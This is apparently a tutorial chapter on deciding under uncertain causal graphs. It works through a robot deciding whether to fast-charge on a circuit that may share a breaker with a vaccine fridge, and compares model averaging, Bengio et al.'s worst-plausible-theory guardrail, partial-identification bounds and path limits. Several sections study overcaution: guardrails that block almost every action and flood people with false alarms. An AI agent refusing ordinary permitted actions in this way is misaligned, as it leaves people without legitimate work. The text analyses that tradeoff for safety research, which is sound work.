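| Rule | Calculation | Probability of harm from fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Use the likeliest graph | separate circuits | 0 |
| Average over the graphs | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 |
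| Use the worst graph with a weight of at least 0.01 | the larger of 0 and 1 | 1 |

An analyst who accepts risks of up to 0.1 would allow fast charging under the average but refuse it under the worst case.

### Averaging over graphs

Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, compares averaging over graphs with the common practice of choosing the most likely graph and treating it as certain. Averaging means choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, where each graph's loss counts in proportion to its weight. Kaptein proves that if the weights are right, no other rule does better on average.

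Expected loss reflects the stakes as well as the probability of harm. Suppose spoiled vaccines are a loss of 1,000 and the delay from slow charging is a loss of 10. With a 0.05 probability of spoilage, fast charging has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so averaging over the graphs favours slow charging. An analyst who relied only on the most likely graph, which predicts no loss from fast charging, would choose fast charging and run a 0.05 risk of spoiling the vaccines.

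According to Kaptein, averaging helps most when the graph is quite uncertain, the candidate graphs call for different actions, and the loss is sensitive to the choice. In the storeroom the doubt is only 5%, but the stakes are high enough for averaging to matter. In 6,400 simulated runs with two variables, averaging reduced the mean loss by 0.103 compared with choosing the likelier graph. The reduction was 0.144 with one discovery method and 0.062 with another. Kaptein estimated the weights by resampling the data and counting how often the method chose each direction. Resampling would not work on the storeroom's log, because both graphs fit every resample equally well.

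Averaging the actions instead of the losses can be dangerous. The best setting is 16 A with separate circuits, but the highest safe current on a shared circuit is 14 A. The weighted average, 15.9 A, would trip a shared breaker. Kaptein's simulations averaged the actions, but they used a smooth quadratic loss, for which averaging the losses gives the same answer. Kaptein warns that averaging actions can fail when the loss has a hard threshold.

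The weights are the weakest part of the method. If the analyst had given the shared circuit a weight of 0.005, fast charging would have an expected loss of 5, and averaging would choose it. The log contains no evidence for preferring 0.05 to 0.005. Kaptein acknowledges that there is no general way to compute such weights, and that averaging with badly calibrated ones can be worse than choosing a single graph.

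### The worst plausible graph

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) describes a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member's theory is correct, but we don't know whose. A majority vote protects us only if most members agree with that member about the danger. Using the highest probability of harm that any member predicts ensures that we don't underestimate the probability under the correct theory. But a single absurd theory could then block every action, so the paper's rule considers only theories that are plausible enough.

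To find the plausible theories, they rank all of them by current weight, w₁ being the largest. The nth theory is plausible if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Let p be the weight that the true theory had before any data. The main result is that if α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory,

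for every action and at every time.

The proof bounds the probability that misleading data will exclude the true theory. If the data come from that theory, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never rises. The probability that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ, meaning that the weight falls from p to δp, is therefore at most δ. Otherwise, the weight stays at or above δp, which is more than α. Since all the weights add up to 1, the true theory then passes the test and is among those consulted.

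In the storeroom, the true graph has a prior weight of 0.05, so a guarantee that holds with 90% probability needs α below 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. With α that small, both graphs are plausible, the bound on harm is 1, and the rule forbids fast charging. With α = 0.1, the graph with the shared circuit would fail the test, the bound would be 0, and the rule would allow fast charging.

The guarantee assumes that the list is countable and includes the true theory with a weight above zero, and that the weights are exact. An analyst who has never thought of a shared circuit gives it no weight, so the average and the worst case are both 0. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on p, the weight of a theory that nobody has identified.

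Bengio and colleagues give another bound for independent observations from one fixed distribution. The bound is the probability of harm under the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and it holds once there are enough data. The proof requires any two theories to predict different observations, but the two storeroom graphs predict the same ones. If the graph with separate circuits gave fast charging a 0.1 chance of harm for some other reason, its product would be 0.095, against 0.05 for the shared circuit. The bound would then be 0.1 instead of 1, and a longer log would not change it.

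A fixed cut-off such as 0.01 can also fail when the graph is large. Suppose 50 arrows are in doubt, each with an independent probability of 0.05, and any one of them would let an action reach the protected variable. The graph with none of these arrows has a weight of 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. Each graph with exactly one has a weight of about 0.004, and graphs with more have even less. Every dangerous graph therefore falls below the cut-off, although their total weight is 0.92. The relative test that uses α is less vulnerable to this, but it is safer to add up the weights of all graphs with a path to the protected variable and apply the cut-off to the total.

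### False alarms in a small test

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose average rewards it has to learn, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 steps for each setting.

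With α close to 0, the worst-case guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. With averaging, there were no explosions when the limit was low, but many when it was higher. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the worst-case rule balances safety and usefulness better. The rule does add the guarantee, but this requires a small α, which leads to many false alarms.

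Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 0.1 per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93. The limit has to be much lower for an action that a robot repeats every day than for one it takes only once.

Excessive caution remains an open problem. Some simple theories fit any amount of data yet wrongly predict that harmless actions will cause harm, and no one has yet proved a limit on how much this hampers an agent. One suggestion is to let the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

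Blocking an action can also carry risks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that compares the predicted probability of harm if an output is given with the probability if it is withheld. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the output if giving it raises the log-odds by more than a threshold. If fast charging raises the chance of vaccines spoiling from 0.001 to 0.05, the log-odds rise by about 4.0. If a failing fridge gives them a 0.04 chance of spoiling anyway, the rise is only about 0.2. The paper's safety guarantee is relative to what the available data support, and it excludes honest mistakes due to missing data. A predictor with no evidence of a shared circuit could therefore meet the standard and still allow fast charging.

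### Planning with several graphs

A planner can use several graphs instead of settling on one. The robot model in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* samples a new graph for each prediction. Using one fixed graph reduced performance by 3.2% in balancing a pole on a cart and by 5.8% in pushing an object with a robot arm.

The same paper reports larger gains over PETS, a bigger model without a causal graph. In simulated driving with noisy position estimates, its method succeeded 85.7% of the time on one route, compared with 55.7% for PETS, and 27% of the time on a steep route, compared with 2.8%. The comparison with a fixed graph, which isolates the benefit of using several graphs, found a much smaller difference, so the gains over PETS may come mostly from ignoring irrelevant inputs.

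The method keeps the probability of every possible arrow between 0.02 and 0.98. In the storeroom, at least one sampled graph in fifty would therefore include the arrow from load to power, but the model still couldn't learn the breaker's threshold from the log.

The causal planning framework in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* uses Bayes' rule to update its joint belief about states and shifts, giving more weight to combinations that better predicted the latest observation. The belief may never settle on one shift, because different shifts can produce the same observations. For example, if a fair coin starts landing heads three times in four, the shift could have turned half its tails into heads, or all its tails into heads and half its heads into tails. The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments, but a small example shows how such a planner would handle the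 storeroom.

Let p now be the weight of the graph with a shared circuit. Suppose that checking the fuse box adds a loss of 1 and always gives the right answer. After the check, the robot charges fast if the circuits are separate and slowly if they aren't.

| Plan | Loss, separate circuits | Loss, shared circuit | Expected loss | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge fast | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000p | 50 |
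| Charge slowly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Check, then choose | 1 | 11 | 1 + 10p | 1.5 |

Each plan's expected loss is a straight line in p, and the best plan at any p is the one with the lowest line. Charging fast is best when p is below about 0.001, checking is best from there up to 0.9, and charging slowly is best above 0.9. In the framework, the lowest expected loss is still made of straight pieces when the shift is unknown, so standard planning algorithms only have to store the lines.

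Checking is best over such a wide range because it adds little loss compared with either mistake. An imperfect check is worth less. If the electrician overlooked a shared circuit one time in ten, the expected loss at p = 0.05 would rise from 1.5 to about 6.5.

### Ranges when the effect is unknown

So far, the graph has determined whether fast charging is harmful. Often, though, a graph shows a path to a protected variable but not the size of the effect. *Partial identification* finds the range of effects compatible with the data and the assumptions.

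To see how this works, suppose we record only whether a charge was fast and whether the fridge became warm. Each charging session then belongs to one of four *response types*:

- the fridge stays cold at either setting
- it becomes warm at either setting
- it becomes warm only under fast charging
- it becomes warm only under slow charging

In the log every charge was slow and the fridge was always cold, so the second and fourth types have probability zero. Any split of the probability between the other two fits the log, so the chance that fast charging warms the fridge could be anything from 0 to 1.

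General methods do the same with more variables. As *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) explains, these methods treat the probabilities of the response types as unknowns, constrain those probabilities to match the data, and find the smallest and largest possible effect. Each experiment adds another constraint. If a dummy load showed that fast charging always cuts the fridge's power, the third type would have probability 1, and the smallest and largest possible effects would both be 1.

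*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes autobound, a software package that takes a graph, a question, assumptions and data, and returns the tightest possible range for the answer. The calculation can be slow, but sometimes a single linear program is enough. Bellot's *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which it is enough, for graphs where each group of confounded variables has at most two hidden causes. The result requires every combination of values to have a positive probability, so it doesn't apply to a log without fast charges.

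A formula for the simplest case shows why records are so little help with a novel state. Whatever the hidden common causes,

P(fast and warm) ≤ P(warm | do(fast)) ≤ P(fast and warm) + P(slow).

*Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) credits these natural bounds to Robins and Manski. If 60% of charges were fast, and 3% of all charges were both fast and followed by a warm fridge, the range would be 0.03 to 0.43. The range is always as wide as the share of charges that were slow, so it runs from 0 to 1 for an action nobody has tried.

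Assuming more structure usually narrows the range, as *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) notes, but a narrow range from the wrong graph can exclude the true effect. When several graphs are plausible, the safe choice is to combine the ranges from all of them. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) mentions this approach for two variables and says it is difficult to extend to larger systems.

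### Limits multiplied along a path

We can use physical knowledge to bound the size of an effect when records aren't enough. If we know how steeply each variable on a path can respond to the one before it, we can multiply these limits to get a limit for the whole path. If there are several paths, we add their limits.

Suppose the charger also warms the room, by at most 0.05 °C per ampere. While the fridge has power, a tenth of any change in the room's temperature reaches it. Raising the current from 4 A to 16 A could then warm the fridge through the room by at most 12 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.06 °C. Without power, the whole change reaches the fridge, so 0.6 °C is a limit that holds in both cases. The sudden jump at the breaker still has no such limit.

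Information theory offers a limit for jumps too. The *data-processing inequality* states that information cannot increase as it passes along a chain, so the information that reaches the end is at most what its narrowest link carries. For the storeroom,

I(C; T) ≤ the smallest of I(C; L), I(L; W) and I(W; T),

where I is mutual information, which the influence score for a single state also uses. The power W is either on or off, so it can carry at most 1 bit.

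That single bit is enough to warm the vaccines by 15 °C, and the harm could be serious even if the figure were much smaller. If the robot charged fast once in a thousand charges, the current and the power would share only about 0.011 bits of information, but that one fast charge would spoil the vaccines.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, analyse a more useful quantity, *total variation*. It is the most that the probability of any event, such as the fridge going above 8 °C, differs between two distributions. For each variable, they compare its distributions under every pair of settings of its direct causes and take the largest total variation as that variable's coefficient. Multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the products gives an upper limit on how much the source can change the probability of any outcome.

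The same paper shows how much an information measure can understate an effect. If a link carries an on/off signal but flips it 45% of the time, its coefficient is 0.1 for total variation and only 0.01 for information.

In the storeroom as described, all three coefficients on the path from the charger to the fridge are 1 or nearly 1, so the limit correctly rules out nothing. If a backup supply kept the fridge running in 98% of overloads, the coefficient for W would fall to 0.02, and fast charging could raise the chance of warm vaccines by at most 2 percentage points. With a loss of 1,000 for warm vaccines, the expected loss from fast charging could still reach 20, twice the loss from charging slowly.

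These coefficients have to hold for every input, including those outside the log. Estimating them from slow charging would give 0 for the breaker, which is the same mistake as leaving out the arrow.

### From evidence to a verdict

The calculations above lead to three possible verdicts. In the table, a path is plausible if the total weight of the graphs that contain it is above the chosen cut-off.

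| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Storeroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | There is no plausible path to the protected variable, and a physical reason supports each absent arrow that matters. Alternatively, a limit that holds in the novel state keeps any effect within bounds. | A small lamp over the hall thermometer, or charging at 10 A once someone has checked the breaker's rating and the other loads |
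| Investigate | There is a plausible path, the effect could be harmful, and a safe check costs less than the mistakes it could prevent. | Fast charging before anyone has opened the fuse box |
| Refuse | The action would push the protected variable outside its limits, or it might do so and no safe, affordable check exists. | Fast charging after a test with a dummy load has tripped the breaker |

A rule that flags most states can cost as much as it saves. Suppose the robot proposes 1,000 novel actions and the rule flags 900, of which nine would each spoil a batch of vaccines worth 1,000. Refusing all 900 at a cost of 10 each comes to 9,000, the same as the value of the nine batches. Having a person check all 900 at a cost of 1 each, and refusing only the nine harmful actions, comes to 990. But someone who sees 99 false alarms for every real one may stop checking carefully. If that person missed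 three of the nine, the total would rise to 3,960.

Checking arrows often takes less work than checking states. If 600 of the 900 alarms come from the same doubt about whether the charger and the fridge share a circuit, you can resolve that doubt for all 600 by checking the fuse box once.
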